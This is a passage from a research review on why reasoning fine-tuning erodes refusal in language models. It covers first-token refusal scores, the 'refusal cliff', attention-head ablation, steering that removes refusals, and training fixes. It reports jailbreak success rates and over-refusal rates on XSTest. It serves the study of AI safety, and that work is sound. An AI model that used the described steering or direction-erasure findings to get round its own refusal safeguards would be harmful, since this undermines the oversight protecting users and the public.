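Longer safety phrases of up to eight tokens worked about as well, with rates of 3.5–10.5% for the Llama model and 15.7–27.8% for the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model. Adding the refusal vectors to the activations at the first token alone reduced the rates to 7.4% and 15.0%. SafeToken, an artificial token that Yang and colleagues trained for the same purpose, reduced successful attacks when placed at the end of the prompt but not at the beginning.

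The inserted word shows that a small change at the start of the trace can have a large effect on the answer. This counts against the strictest version of the view, because the word comes after the prompt and should have made no difference if the prompt had already fixed the outcome. The result is consistent with a milder version, in which the prompt makes a certain kind of opening very likely and the opening then leads to the answer.

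The experiment also doesn't establish that the drop in the refusal score causes harmful answers. A safety-related word could work simply by introducing the subject of safety, which can then influence every later token. Placing a neutral word in the same position would help separate the two explanations. Some of the effect may also come from a greater tendency to refuse in general. The eight-token phrase raised over-refusal on XSTest from 5.2% to 22.4% in the Llama model and from 13.2% to 38.0% in the Qwen model.

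### Starting to think or deciding to comply

A chat model's first token begins its reply to the user, which often opens with "I'm sorry" when the model is about to refuse. A reasoning model's first token begins its trace, which nearly always opens with "Okay" or "Alright", whether the model later refuses or complies. Part of the measured drop may therefore come from starting to think rather than from deciding to comply.

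The way Yang and colleagues built the refusal score makes this more likely. They chose the attention heads by their effect on whether the next token was "Sure" or the "I" that typically begins a refusal. The resulting vectors may partly reflect whether the model is about to apologise. A reasoning model about to write "Okay" would then get a low score even if it went on to refuse a few sentences later.

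Yang and colleagues also compared traces that ended in refusal with traces that ended in harmful answers. In both groups, words such as "Okay" rose to the top of the model's predictions in the deeper layers, while "I" and "Sorry" fell. In the last layer, "Okay" and "Alright" together had almost all the probability. The researchers describe the affirmative opening as a basic property of how these models start reasoning. Because this opening occurs with both outcomes, it can't by itself explain why a model refuses one request and answers another.

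Harmless prompts offer another check, because they give a model nothing to refuse. Yang and colleagues found the pattern less consistent on these prompts. R1-Distill-Llama-8B still showed a noticeable drop at the first token, while R1-Distill-Qwen-7B stayed fairly stable. The Llama model also had by far the largest widening on harmful prompts, so at least some of that figure probably reflects the start of reasoning. Yang and colleagues don't give a comparable percentage for harmless prompts to subtract from the 189%.

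The drop also wasn't larger in the model that complied more often. The gap widened by 20% for the Qwen model and 189% for the Llama model, yet the Qwen model gave harmful answers more often. Two models are too few to establish a trend, and their scores come from different chat models. Still, if the drop explained most of the lost refusals, it should be larger in the model that lost more of them.

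Another result suggests that harmful words in a request have less influence on how the reasoning models begin their responses. Yang and colleagues estimated how much each word of the prompt contributed to the first token of the response. In the reasoning models, the strongest instruction or formatting token contributed about 3.3 to 3.5 times as much as the strongest harmful word, compared with about 1.9 to 2.2 times in the chat models. But the first token being explained was "Okay" in the reasoning models and "Sorry" in the chat models, and a harmful word would naturally contribute more to an apology. Within the reasoning models, the ratio was 3.28 for responses that eventually refused and 3.50 for harmful answers, a much smaller difference than the one between the two types of model.

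### Prediction and causation

A probe can predict an outcome well even if the outcome isn't settled yet. Suppose a model refuses 90% of one kind of prompt and 10% of another, the two kinds are equally common, and chance settles each case during the trace. A probe that detects only the kind of prompt would have an AUROC of 0.90, within the range that Ri and colleagues report. Their text-only control doesn't rule this out, because it used the first word of the trace rather than the text of the prompt. A classifier trained on the prompt text would show how much of the result comes from recognising types of request.

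Evidence from steering is mixed. In *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026) gave yes-or-no questions to five chat models and trained probes on the activations just before the models' reasoning to predict their answers. Steering along the probe's direction changed the answers more often than steering along random directions. In a reasoning model, the probe predicted answers with some success, but steering rarely changed them. The method may suit reasoning models less well, but the result shows that steering along a probe's direction does not always change an answer the probe can predict.

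Steering experiments also tend to change more than the model's initial state. Cox and colleagues and Esakkiraja and colleagues both kept steering while the model wrote its reasoning, so the changed answers may depend on changes made along the way. Yamaguchi and colleagues erased refusal directions throughout the output, including one extracted from the end of the prompt. This made reasoning models comply more often, though the method works less reliably on them than on chat models. It also typically reduced their scores on ordinary reasoning tests by 5–30%. *Beyond a Single Direction* concludes that a model's activations and its written trace both help maintain a refusal.

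An early decision may also reflect how easy the question is. For the chat models that Cox and colleagues tested, the probe's AUROC was above 0.9 in 14 of 15 cases across three tasks. On logical deduction, where writing out the reasoning generally helped most, it ranged from 0.69 to 0.88. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) found a similar difference in DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120b. The final answer was readable very early for questions that mainly test recall, while difficult science questions involved more genuine reasoning.

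Recognising a harmful request may be closer to recall, in which case a correct early refusal needs no long deliberation. The concern is whether a model can correct a wrong early decision. Boppana and colleagues found that visible turning points, such as backtracking, appeared almost only in responses where the probe also detected a large shift in the expected answer. In safety traces, the text can show a change of mind after the outcome is already settled, which suggests that models may not use their reasoning in the same way when deciding whether to refuse.

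### Prediction in the s1.1 models

Most of this evidence comes from models whose developers trained them to refuse, or from distilled models that may never have refused reliably. Chan, Yong and Bach (2025) studied the s1.1 models, which did start from safety-trained chat models, in *Can We Predict Alignment Before Models Finish Thinking?* They trained probes on the activations to predict whether the final answer to a harmful request would be safe. For the 7-billion-parameter model, the F1 score for safe answers rose steadily from about 50% with none of the trace to 75–80% with all of it. Random guessing scored about 27% in a related test. Reliable prediction required about half the trace.

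The probe therefore had some information at the start, but much less than later. Part of this early weakness comes from training the probe on complete traces and then applying it to earlier positions. But probes trained specifically for the first few sentences did no better, scoring only 35–40% when the answer was still far off. Ri and colleagues trained on thousands of prompts, whereas this test used the 313 in StrongReject, so a larger dataset might reveal a stronger early signal.

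The written trace predicted the outcome even less well. With complete traces from s1.1-7B, the probe scored 69% on StrongReject, compared with 52% for GPT-4.1-nano reading the text. People also did worse than the probe in a smaller test. This supports the idea that the text doesn't fully reveal what the model will do, but it doesn't mean the outcome was fixed from the start. Chan and colleagues caution that the link between activations and answers could be only a correlation.

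None of these experiments compares first-token predictions before and after reasoning fine-tuning. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and s1.1-7B would be a suitable pair. If fine-tuning mainly changes how the model responds at the end of the prompt, the first-token probe should predict most of the changes from refusal to compliance. If the probe can't predict them there but can halfway through the trace, the reasoning itself must account for more of the lost refusals.

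## The view that refusal is suppressed at the end of the reasoning

A model might also keep its inclination to refuse through most of the trace and lose it just before the answer. Yin, Leong and colleagues (2025), in *Refusal Falls Off a Cliff*, argue that this happens in many reasoning models with weak safety. They trained a probe to estimate whether a model will refuse and applied it to every token of the prompt and the trace. On harmful requests, the probe's score climbed, levelled off at a high value and then dropped sharply at the last few tokens before the answer. They call this drop the refusal cliff.

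### The probe and the cliff

Yin and colleagues studied ten reasoning models, five of them distilled and five that they class as trained by reinforcement learning. The probe is a logistic regression on the last layer's activation:

refusal score = σ(W · h + b), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ)

Here h is the activation, W is a list of weights, and b is a constant. A weighted sum of 2 gives a score of 0.88, and a sum of −2 gives 0.12. The researchers fitted the weights on 256 examples, each with a prompt, a trace and the marker that closes the trace. They took the activation at the final token, where the model is about to begin its answer. The probe classified more than 95% of held-out examples correctly, and they report that it also did well on JailbreakBench, a separate set of requests.

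In the less safe models, the refusal score dropped at the tokens that close the trace, which are almost identical in every response. The drop was larger in deeper layers. Before it, the score was about as high as in safer models from the same families. Two of those safer models, Phi-4-Reasoning and Qwen3-Thinking, showed little or no drop, and the score sometimes rose at the end. Yin and colleagues conclude that the less safe models recognise the harm and intend to refuse, but that something suppresses this intention at the last moment. Yang and colleagues measured refusal differently, and their score dropped at the first token of the trace in some of the same distilled models.

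The closing tokens might lower the score in any trace simply because they are formatting. Yin and colleagues argue against this by noting that traces for harmless prompts end with the same tokens and show no cliff. But those scores start low, so they have little room to drop. The safer models are better evidence, because their scores are high and their traces also close with a marker.

Yin and colleagues also cut traces short, inserted the closing marker and made the model answer immediately. The drop became smaller and the model refused more often. Since the marker was the same as before, something in the later part of the trace must also contribute, perhaps a plan or a partial answer. The loss of refusal may therefore become visible at the end of the trace even if its cause lies earlier.

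The study doesn't compare models before and after reasoning training. Since the 7- and 8-billion-parameter distilled models started as pretrained models, a refusal cliff in them can't show that reasoning training suppressed refusals they once had.

### Tracing the drop to attention heads

The closing tokens hardly vary, so any information about the request has to reach them from earlier tokens. Attention heads carry this information, each adding a vector to the activation at the current position. R1-Distill-Llama-8B has 1,024 heads, 32 in each of its 32 layers.

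To estimate what a head contributes to the drop, Yin and colleagues took its output at the closing tokens, set the outputs of the other heads in its layer to zero, and passed the resulting vector Δh to the probe without applying σ:

head score = W · Δh + b

Suppose, with invented numbers, that W is (1, −2), b is 0, and a head adds the vector (0.5, 1). The head's score is 1 × 0.5 − 2 × 1 = −1.5. If the weighted sum would be 2 without this head, the head lowers it to 0.5, and the refusal score falls from 0.88 to 0.62.

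Only a small share of heads had strongly negative scores. Yin and colleagues call these "refusal suppression heads" and found them scattered across the deeper layers. The method measures only what a head adds directly, so it misses any effect the head has by changing what later layers do.

Yin and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis also leaves out the feed-forward blocks, the other main component of each layer. Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*, traced how the chat model OLMo-3-7B-Instruct produces its refusal signal at the end of the prompt. Feed-forward blocks contributed 38% of that signal. Among the attention heads, 67 were needed to account for 80% of the measured effect. The heads that suppress refusal after a reasoning trace could still be few, but mapping only attention may make the mechanism look more concentrated than it is.

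### Switching the heads off

Yin and colleagues then set the output of the most negative heads to zero and rescaled the remaining activations to keep the text coherent. Switching off 10% of heads more than doubled the refusal score. This was close to guaranteed, since they had picked those heads for lowering it.

The effect on the model's answers is more informative: switching off only 3% of heads, which would be about 31 in R1-Distill-Llama-8B, brought the attack success rate below 10%. Without intervention, the rates on JailbreakBench were 32.0% for that model and 31.2% for R1-Distill-Qwen-7B. Llama Guard 4 classified the answers.

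Yin and colleagues don't describe a comparison with randomly chosen heads, so some of the improvement could come from disrupting the model in general. They limited this test to 3% of heads because switching off many more can make the output collapse, and a safety classifier may well label garbled text as safe. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026) includes such a comparison, for multiple-choice questions on hazardous subjects, where requiring a one-letter answer makes chat models less likely to refuse. In Llama-3.1-8B, switching off the ten heads that most favoured the answer letter raised the estimated refusal probability from under 1% to about 5%, while switching off random heads from the same layers changed almost nothing. The effect was weaker in Qwen3-8B.

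The intervention also scaled the heads' outputs at every position, so the model wrote its whole trace with those heads switched off. It may have refused because it reasoned differently from the beginning. Switching off the heads only at the closing tokens, while keeping the original trace, would test more directly whether they suppress refusal at the end of the reasoning.

Yin and colleagues also warn that removing a head may harm unrelated abilities, because one head can serve several purposes, and that other parts of the model may compensate for its absence. They present the ablation mainly as evidence about the mechanism and propose a different repair.

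### Choosing training data by the size of the drop

If a model already recognises harm and loses its refusal only at the end, a little well-chosen training might be enough to restore it. Yin and colleagues' method, Cliff-as-a-Judge, ranks training prompts by a misalignment score:

misalignment score = I − I′

The method scores each prompt by I − I′, where I is the highest refusal score during the trace and I′ is the refusal score at the end. A prompt whose refusal score drops from 0.9 to 0.2 gets 0.7, while one that drops from 0.3 to 0.1 gets 0.2. The method therefore favours prompts that the probe flags strongly during the trace and leaves out those it never flags. The paper's introduction instead uses the absolute difference between the average plateau score and the final score, which would also select prompts whose refusal score rises at the end.

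Yin and colleagues applied the method to about 40,000 training examples from WildJailbreak and fine-tuned the models on the 700 with the largest drops. They compared this with training on the full set, on examples selected by keywords, and on examples selected by Llama Guard.

| Training examples | Number | JailbreakBench, Llama-8B | JailbreakBench, Qwen-7B | WildJailbreak, Llama-8B | WildJailbreak, Qwen-7B |
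|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 32.0% | 31.2% | 19.0% | 38.0% |
| All | About 40,000 | 2.5% | 1.0% | 2.0% | 1.0% |
| Selected by keywords | 21,566 | 1.0% | 2.5% | 5.2% | 2.4% |
| Selected by Llama Guard | 5,616 | 4.0% | 1.5% | 6.5% | 1.8% |
| Largest drops | 700 | 5.0% | 3.0% | 6.0% | 6.0% |

The paper gives two figures for the share of data used. The abstract's 1.7% is the one to use because it agrees with the table, where 700 out of 40,000 examples is 1.75%. The introduction's 1.3% would be only 520 examples. The introduction also gives the resulting attack success rates as below 5%, but three of the four rates in the table are 5.0% or 6.0%.

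Training on 700 examples removed most of the harmful answers, but left two to six times as many as training on the full set did. It also did less damage to other abilities. Accuracy on MMLU-Pro, a difficult multiple-choice test, fell by 1.0 percentage point for the Llama model and 0.7 for the Qwen model, compared with 2.0 and 2.5 after training on the full set. These smaller drops could be due to the shorter training, regardless of which examples the researchers chose.

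Yin and colleagues report no comparison with 700 randomly chosen examples. Small safety datasets often work well even when the cliff isn't used to select them. Yang and colleagues tested the roughly 1,000 examples of STAR-1 on the same two distilled models, and the attack success rate on StrongReject fell from 37.3% to 0.3% for the Llama model and from 49.2% to 0.2% for the Qwen model. Over-refusal on XSTest rose from 5.2% to 25.2% for Llama and from 13.2% to 41.6% for Qwen. Yin and colleagues report no test of over-refusal, so their training may have increased it too. The success of 700 examples shows that the models need little data to start refusing again, but it is weak evidence that the cliff identifies the right examples.

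### Whether the probe reads refusal or harm

The main difficulty with the account is how Yin and colleagues trained the probe. All the refusals in the training data were responses to harmful requests from AdvBench, and all the ordinary answers came from harmless conversations in UltraChat.

| Request | Model refused | Model answered |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful | Used (AdvBench) | Not used |
| Harmless | Not used | Used (UltraChat) |

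A probe that detected only harmful subject matter would classify all of these examples correctly, so high accuracy can't show that the probe detects an intention to refuse. The seemingly steady intention through the trace may be steady recognition of harm, which s1.1-7B also showed on requests it went on to answer.

Models appear to represent harmfulness and refusal separately. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, found that steering along a harmfulness direction could make a model treat harmless instructions as harmful, while steering along a refusal direction tended to produce refusals without changing whether the model treated the instructions as harmful. They also fine-tuned models to accept harmful instructions and found that the models' internal representation of harmfulness barely changed. If reasoning training acts similarly, a probe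 for harmfulness would still score harmful requests highly in a model that no longer refuses them.

The choice of examples can hide the separation between harmfulness and refusal. In OpenAI's reasoning model gpt-oss-20b, Reblitz-Richardson found a cosine similarity of 0.16 between the directions for harmfulness and refusal. But when the two directions came from overlapping sets of prompts, their similarity was 0.977 at the end of the prompt, which the paper describes as close to tautological, and 0.49 in the reasoning trace. *HARC* (2026) reports that some jailbreaks weaken the harmfulness signal and others the refusal signal. A probe that mixes the two signals would give a lower reading in both cases.

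The probe might even be detecting how a prompt is phrased rather than whether it is harmful. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *False Sense of Security*, trained similar last-layer probes to separate harmful from harmless prompts in ordinary chat models. The probes were more than 98% accurate on prompts from the datasets used in training. They then replaced the harmful content of AdvBench requests with innocent content but kept the sentence structure, and the probes still labelled over 70% of the requests malicious. Rewording the same innocent requests restored most of the accuracy. Yin and colleagues' probe reads activations after a full trace and stayed accurate on JailbreakBench, so it may depend less on the phrasing of the prompt, although all the refusals in its training data came from AdvBench.

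How they labelled refusals could also matter. They searched the first 32 tokens of each response for phrases such as "I'm sorry". In a hand-labelled sample from R1-Distill-Llama-8B, *Beyond a Single Direction* found that phrase matching identified only 36% of refusals, although it never labelled an answer as a refusal. The probe therefore learned from refusals that open with a stock apology, and may partly detect that the next words will be "I'm sorry".

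This suggests another explanation for the cliff. At the closing tokens, where the probe was trained, its score seems to follow behaviour, since it is low in models that often comply and high in those that usually refuse. In the middle of the trace, the score may mostly reflect the harmful subject. The score could then drop because the probe starts to measure what the model will say next instead of what the trace is about, even if the model was never likely to refuse.

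The ablation answers part of this objection because Llama Guard classified the model's actual answers, so the fall in attack success doesn't depend on what the probe measures. If a random-head comparison confirmed the result, it would show that the selected heads affect whether the model complies, but not what they suppress. Yong and Bach made s1.1-7B refuse more often by raising its perceived harm, so removing heads that weaken perceived harm could have the same effect as removing heads that weaken refusal. Asking the altered model to classify requests as harmful or harmless would help distinguish these explanations. So would training a probe only on harmful requests, to separate those the model refused from those it answered.

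*Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?* comes closer to that design, because it groups responses to harmful prompts by their outcome. It found that the separation between the groups was weak in mid-trace and rose at the end, which fits either explanation of the cliff. But it also found strong separation at the first token. Suppression at the end doesn't predict this, because it implies that the model starts both kinds of response with much the same intention.

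A test on R1-Distill-Llama-8B also suggests that the end of the trace has limited control over the answer. In steering experiments from *Beyond a Single Direction*, a direction extracted at the end of the trace reversed only 43% of refusals when the trace was kept fixed. A direction extracted at the end of the prompt reversed 39% with the trace present and 70% with it removed. However, these experiments pushed the model towards compliance, while the cliff concerns harmful answers that should have been refusals, and the trace may not influence compliance and refusal equally.

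## The view that training alters parts shared by reasoning and safety

A model may use some of the same components to solve problems and to refuse requests. If so, training that adjusts them for mathematics could weaken refusal as a side effect. The earlier accounts place the failure at a particular point in a response, but this one places it in the model's weights, so the damage could show up anywhere in a response. *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* treats such a tension between completing tasks and refusing them as plausible, but not as an identified cause. The account can be tested. If it is right, training that demands more reasoning should weaken refusal more, and disabling the shared components should impair both reasoning and refusal.

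### Fine-tuning on three mathematics sets

In *When Thinking Backfires*, Yan, Xu and colleagues (2025) call a loss of safety that comes with stronger reasoning "reasoning-induced misalignment". They fine-tuned eight models from the Qwen, Phi, Mistral and OLMo families with LoRA, which keeps the original weights fixed and trains a small set of added ones. Four were ordinary models and four were mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of their weights for each token. GPT-4.1 then scored the models' answers to the 300 harmful requests in HEx-PHI from 1 to 5, and a score of 3 or more counted as harmful.

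| Training set | Content | Average change in harmful answers (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| MATH401 | Arithmetic without worked steps | +0.94 |
| MATH500 | Competition problems with solutions | +0.96 |
| GSM8K | School-level word problems with solutions | +4.96 |

Yan and colleagues conclude that harder problems do more damage. But they class GSM8K as the hardest set, although MATH500 contains competition problems. GSM8K is also far larger, with about 7,400 examples. Three passes through it come to about 22,000 training examples, while seven passes come to only 2,800 for MATH401 and 3,500 for MATH500. The amount of training could explain the result just as well as difficulty does.

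The change also varied widely between models. After training on GSM8K, the rate of harmful answers rose by 14.2 points for Mixtral-8x7B, 11.3 for Mistral-7B, 8.7 for Qwen3-4B and 5.8 for Phi-3.5-Mini. In the other four models, it changed by less than 1 point. All of these rises are far smaller than the losses in the s1.1 models. Non-mathematical training also raised the rate in the four ordinary models, by an average of 5.8 points for logic puzzles and 3.1 for commonsense questions.

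### A copying task with the same texts

Since almost any fine-tuning can weaken refusals, Yan and colleagues needed a comparison dataset that required no reasoning. They kept the story in each GSM8K problem but replaced the question with one that a model could answer by copying from the text. For example, they changed a question about how many clips Natalia sold in two months to one about what she sold.

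| Model | Change after GSM8K | Change after the copying task |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo2-1B | +0.29 | −4.77 |
| OLMoE-7x1B | −0.42 | −4.39 |
| Qwen3-4B | +8.70 | −2.18 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | −0.05 | −3.66 |
| Phi-3.5-Mini | +5.75 | −0.55 |
| Phi-3.5-MoE | 0.00 | −5.32 |
| Mistral-7B | +11.28 | +7.16 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | +16.64 | +13.31 |
| Average | +5.27 | −0.05 |

The GSM8K average is 5.27 here rather than 4.96 mainly because the paper gives a higher figure for Mixtral-8x7B in this comparison.

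The copying average is near zero (−0.05) because falls in six models offset large rises in the two Mistral models. In those two, copying caused most of the rise in harmful answers that GSM8K caused, so reasoning can't be the main cause there. The model-by-model differences support the account better than the averages do. In all eight models, harmful answers were 3.3 to 10.9 points more common after the reasoning version than after the copying version. But the two versions also differ in length, since a copied answer is one short sentence and a worked solution is usually longer. Long answers that require no reasoning would make a better control.

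### Reasoning that saves effort

To find out what in the reasoning might do the damage, Yan and colleagues asked GPT-4o-mini to look for recurring faults in Qwen3-4B's responses to mathematics problems and harmful requests. They group the faults into three "effort-minimising reasoning patterns":

- **Confirmatory reasoning:** the model looks for support for its first answer without checking it.
- **Heuristic reliance:** it falls back on familiar shortcuts.
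- **Instruction deviation:** it settles for following only part of what the user asked.

Confirmatory reasoning resembles the excuses in Yong and Bach's traces. The hypothesis is that a model learns such habits while training on mathematics and then applies them to harmful requests.

For the training test, the researchers used a version of GSM8K with longer, model-written traces. GPT-4o-mini edited each trace in two ways, once to remove the patterns and once to add them, keeping the result correct and the two sets similar in length. After training on traces without the patterns, harmful answers became less common in five of the eight models, though the average rate across all eight rose by about 1.8 points. After training on traces with the patterns, harmful answers became more common in all eight models, by an average of about 14.9 points.

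Trace length therefore can't explain the difference. The content of the traces mattered most in Phi-3.5-Mini (−6.8 without the patterns and +21.3 with them) and Qwen3-4B (−5.7 and +22.2). Content made almost no difference in OLMo2-1B. Mixtral-8x7B became much less safe even without the patterns (+29.2).

The result doesn't show how much damage ordinary reasoning data do through these patterns, because the comparison has no group trained on the unedited traces. The third pattern also adds fairly serious faults, including making things up and trying to game an evaluation, so the edited traces may be closer to examples of bad conduct than to normal worked solutions. And a model could pick up careless habits from its data even if reasoning and refusal share no particular components.

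### Disabling safety-critical neurons

The evidence for shared components comes from individual neurons. A neuron here is one entry in the activations of a model's feed-forward blocks. Yan and colleagues looked for the neurons most closely linked to refusal:

1. They made a second version of each HEx-PHI request by adding a criminal purpose, such as a plan to launder money. This made refusal more likely. Qwen3-4B's rate of harmful answers fell from 22.9% to 5%.
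2. They ran the model on both versions and recorded each neuron's highest activation across the request and the response.
3. For each pair, they selected the neurons whose activation rose most when the criminal purpose was present.
4. They kept only the neurons selected for every pair.

They then set these neurons to zero while the model ran and compared the effect with that of disabling the same number of randomly chosen neurons. The table shows the average changes in percentage points.

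| Neurons disabled | Harmful answers | Mathematics accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Safety-critical | +13.26 | −18.19 |
| Random | −2.19 | −7.32 |

The neurons clearly matter for refusal, and removing them worsens performance in mathematics, as the account predicts. But the same pattern could appear if the neurons are important for most tasks. The method selects neurons that become strongly active, and removing those may do more general damage than removing random ones. A fairer control would remove neurons with similar activation levels, and testing an unrelated skill such as translation would show whether the overlap is specific to reasoning. The selected neurons might also respond to the added words about crime rather than to refusal.

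*Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct* (2025) also supports the idea of overlap. Its experiments found no separate part of the weights or activations devoted to safety, and the parts with the strongest effect on behaviour amplified useful and harmful responses alike. This makes it plausible that reasoning training would disturb refusal, but it also suggests that the overlap may not be specific to reasoning, so training for almost any skill might disturb refusal in the same way.

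*Alignment-Weighted DPO* (2026) describes the opposite intervention and reports that a model still refused harmful prompts after the researchers switched off the attention heads that mattered most for reasoning. Refusal thus seems to depend little on the components used for reasoning, even if mathematics depends on some of the neurons that support refusal. The two results are compatible because they concern different components and the dependence could be one-way.

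### Reciprocal activation shift

Disabling neurons shows what a model depends on, but not what fine-tuning changes. For that, Yan and colleagues compared activations before and after training. They call their measure reciprocal activation shift:

reciprocal activation shift = 2ab / (a + b)

Here a measures how much neurons' activations shrink on harmful requests, and b measures how much they grow on mathematics problems. The formula is the harmonic mean of the two, which is high only when both are high, so a model whose activations grow a lot on mathematics problems but barely shrink on harmful requests gets a low score. For example, if a is 0.4 and b is 0.6, the score is 2 × 0.4 × 0.6 / 1 = 0.48, but if a is 0.05 and b is 0.95, it is 2 × 0.05 × 0.95 / 1 = 0.095, although the ordinary average is 0.5 in both cases.

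The definition of a has a weakness in that a few neurons whose activations end up close to zero can dominate the total. A neuron whose activation falls from x to y contributes |(x − y) / y × x|, so a fall from 2 to 1 contributes 2, while a fall from 2 to 0.1 contributes 38. The same happens in b with neurons that start close to zero.

In all four ordinary models, reciprocal activation shift was higher after training on traces with the effort-minimising patterns than on traces without them. To test whether the shift also tracks the loss of refusals as training proceeds, Yan and colleagues saved eight checkpoints during training on GSM8K. They correlated several measures, including KL divergence from the original model's predictions, with the change in harmful answers.

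| Measure | OLMo2-1B | Qwen3-4B | Phi-3.5-Mini | Mistral-7B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reciprocal shift, safety-critical neurons | 0.71 | 0.89 | 0.30 | 0.71 | 0.65 |
| Reciprocal shift, random neurons | 0.68 | −0.67 | 0.02 | 0.20 | 0.06 |
| KL divergence | 0.89 | 0.70 | 0.13 | −0.80 | 0.23 |
| Growth on mathematics only (b) | 0.78 | 0.76 | −0.18 | 0.79 | 0.54 |
| Shrinkage on harmful requests only (a) | 0.48 | −0.46 | 0.61 | −0.31 | 0.08 |

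Reciprocal shift has the highest average, but with only eight checkpoints, a correlation must reach about 0.71 to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level. Only Qwen3-4B is well above this threshold, and Phi-3.5-Mini is far below it. The checkpoints also come from a single training run, in which many quantities rise together just because training continues.

The last two rows give another reason for doubt. If damage to safety-related activations explained the lost refusals, a alone should predict them well, but its correlations average 0.08. Most of the predictive power seems to come from b, the growth on mathematics. When the researchers repeated the test on logic puzzles, the average correlation was 0.58 for reciprocal shift and 0.56 for b alone. Reciprocal shift may therefore mostly measure how much the model has learned, with the safety side adding little information.

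### Coupled directions for reasoning and safety

In *Mitigating Reasoning-Induced Misalignment via Safety-Direction Penalty*, Zhu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) looked for the overlap in directions rather than neurons. (A different group measured the snowball effect.) They fine-tuned the 3- and 7-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5-Instruct on 10,000 reasoning traces covering mathematics, code and general problems. The share of harmful answers on HEx-PHI rose from 10.0% to 20.3% for the smaller model and from 13.3% to 25.3% for the larger.

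In each original model, they extracted two directions at every layer. For safety, they paired each of 520 harmful requests with a refusal and a compliant reply, then subtracted the average activation for compliance from the average for refusal. For reasoning, they subtracted the average for incorrect solutions from the average for correct ones. They then computed the cosine similarity between the two directions, after correcting for activation entries that vary together. The similarity was negative in both models from the early or middle layers onward, so moving toward correct reasoning also meant moving slightly away from refusal. It averaged about −0.13 in the layers they identified as most relevant to safety.

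The reasoning direction may partly separate text written by people from text written by the model, because the correct solutions were reference answers from the datasets and the incorrect ones were the model's own attempts. The safety direction may also reflect the wording of the one fixed paragraph used for every refusal. A negative similarity between the two directions could therefore reflect differences in style as well as a relationship between reasoning and safety.

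To see whether fine-tuning moved the models as predicted, Zhu and colleagues measured the displacement at each layer:

d = (activation after fine-tuning − activation before) · safety direction

A negative displacement means a move away from refusal. In the 7-billion-parameter model, the displacement was negative in all five selected layers and averaged −7.08. In the smaller model, it was positive in some layers and negative in others, and averaged near zero (−0.013). Harmful answers rose by a similar amount in both models, so a consistent move away from refusal can't be the whole explanation.

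The researchers also report that harm increased more on requests with larger shifts away from safety, with correlations of 0.475 and 0.277 in the two models. These figures cover only the requests whose harm scores changed, about a third of the total. It is also puzzling that the correlations are positive. If negative displacement means a move away from refusal, its correlation with rising harm should be negative, unless the researchers subtracted the later harm score from the earlier one.

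### Penalising movement along the safety direction

If training shifts a model along the safety direction, a penalty on that movement might preserve refusal. Zhu and colleagues' Safety-Direction Penalty adds one term to the training loss:

total loss = ordinary loss + γ × average of d² over the chosen layers

The weight γ was 0.5 in their main experiments. For example, if two layers have displacements of −2 and +1, the average of d² is (4 + 1) / 2 = 2.5, which adds 0.5 × 2.5 = 1.25 to the loss. Because d is squared, the penalty discourages movement in either direction, including towards refusal. The model trains only on reasoning data, but the researchers need harmful requests beforehand to find the safety direction.

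| Model and test | Original | Fine-tuned | Fine-tuned with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3B, harmful answers | 10.0% | 20.3% | 10.0% |
| 7B, harmful answers | 13.3% | 25.3% | 11.3% |
| 3B, GPQA accuracy | 29.7% | 28.6% | 25.9% |
| 7B, GPQA accuracy | 33.3% | 35.7% | 31.3% |

The penalty brought harmful answers back to about their original level, but accuracy on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, fell below that of the original models. Results on competition mathematics were mixed and varied a good deal between runs. Fine-tuning without the penalty had not improved reasoning much, so the experiment is a limited test of whether the penalty preserves reasoning gains.

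The results also depended on which layers were penalized. In the smaller model, a penalty on seven layers reduced harmful answers only to 18.7%, because the displacement in later layers remained, while extending it to 14 layers gave the 10.0% result. In the larger model, extending the penalty from five layers to nine raised the rate from 11.3% to 19.3%. The strength of the penalty had no consistent effect either. In the smaller model, a γ of 0.01 gave 7.7% harmful answers, 0.1 gave 18.0% and 0.5 gave 10.0%. If restraining movement along this direction restored refusal, a stronger penalty should generally have worked better. A penalty along a random direction would be a useful comparison.

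The repaired models also behaved differently from each other. The penalty reduced the share of harmful requests for which the larger model wrote a reasoning trace from 60% to 18%. When the model did write a trace, its answer was harmful about as often with the penalty (42%) as without it (39%). The penalty therefore helped mainly by stopping the model from reasoning about these requests.

The smaller model wrote a trace every time, and the share of responses with a harmful answer fell from 42% to 10%. But 181 of its 300 responses got stuck in repetitive reasoning, and 56 of those contained some harmful content. Zhu and colleagues counted all 181 as refusals. Adding the 56 to the 30 harmful answers gives 28.7%, a more relevant figure for anyone who can read the traces. The researchers give no matching count for the model without the penalty.

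### Where the harm does not appear

Zhu and colleagues count a case as reasoning-induced misalignment only if safety gets worse while reasoning holds steady or improves. They found it in just two of the settings they tried.

| Starting model | Training data | Harmful answers before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | Reasoning traces | 10.0% | 20.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Reasoning traces | 13.3% | 25.3% |
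| Qwen2.5-14B, two runs | Reasoning traces | 7.0% | 6.3% and 4.7% |
| Gemma 3 4B | Reasoning traces | 12.7% | 5.0% |
| Ministral 3 3B | Reasoning traces | 34.0% | 30.7% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | MetaMathQA | 10.0% | 12.7% |

MetaMathQA has step-by-step solutions but no markers around the reasoning. The Gemma and Ministral runs used different amounts of data than the smaller Qwen runs did. Ministral also lost more than half of its accuracy on GPQA, so its result is weak evidence about the effects of successful reasoning training.

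The 14-billion-parameter model more likely avoided the problem because it hardly learned to write traces than because of its size. After fine-tuning, it wrote a trace for at most one of the 300 harmful requests and for none of the reasoning problems in the tests. The s1.1 models with 14 and 32 billion parameters were at least as large, yet they lost most of their refusals.

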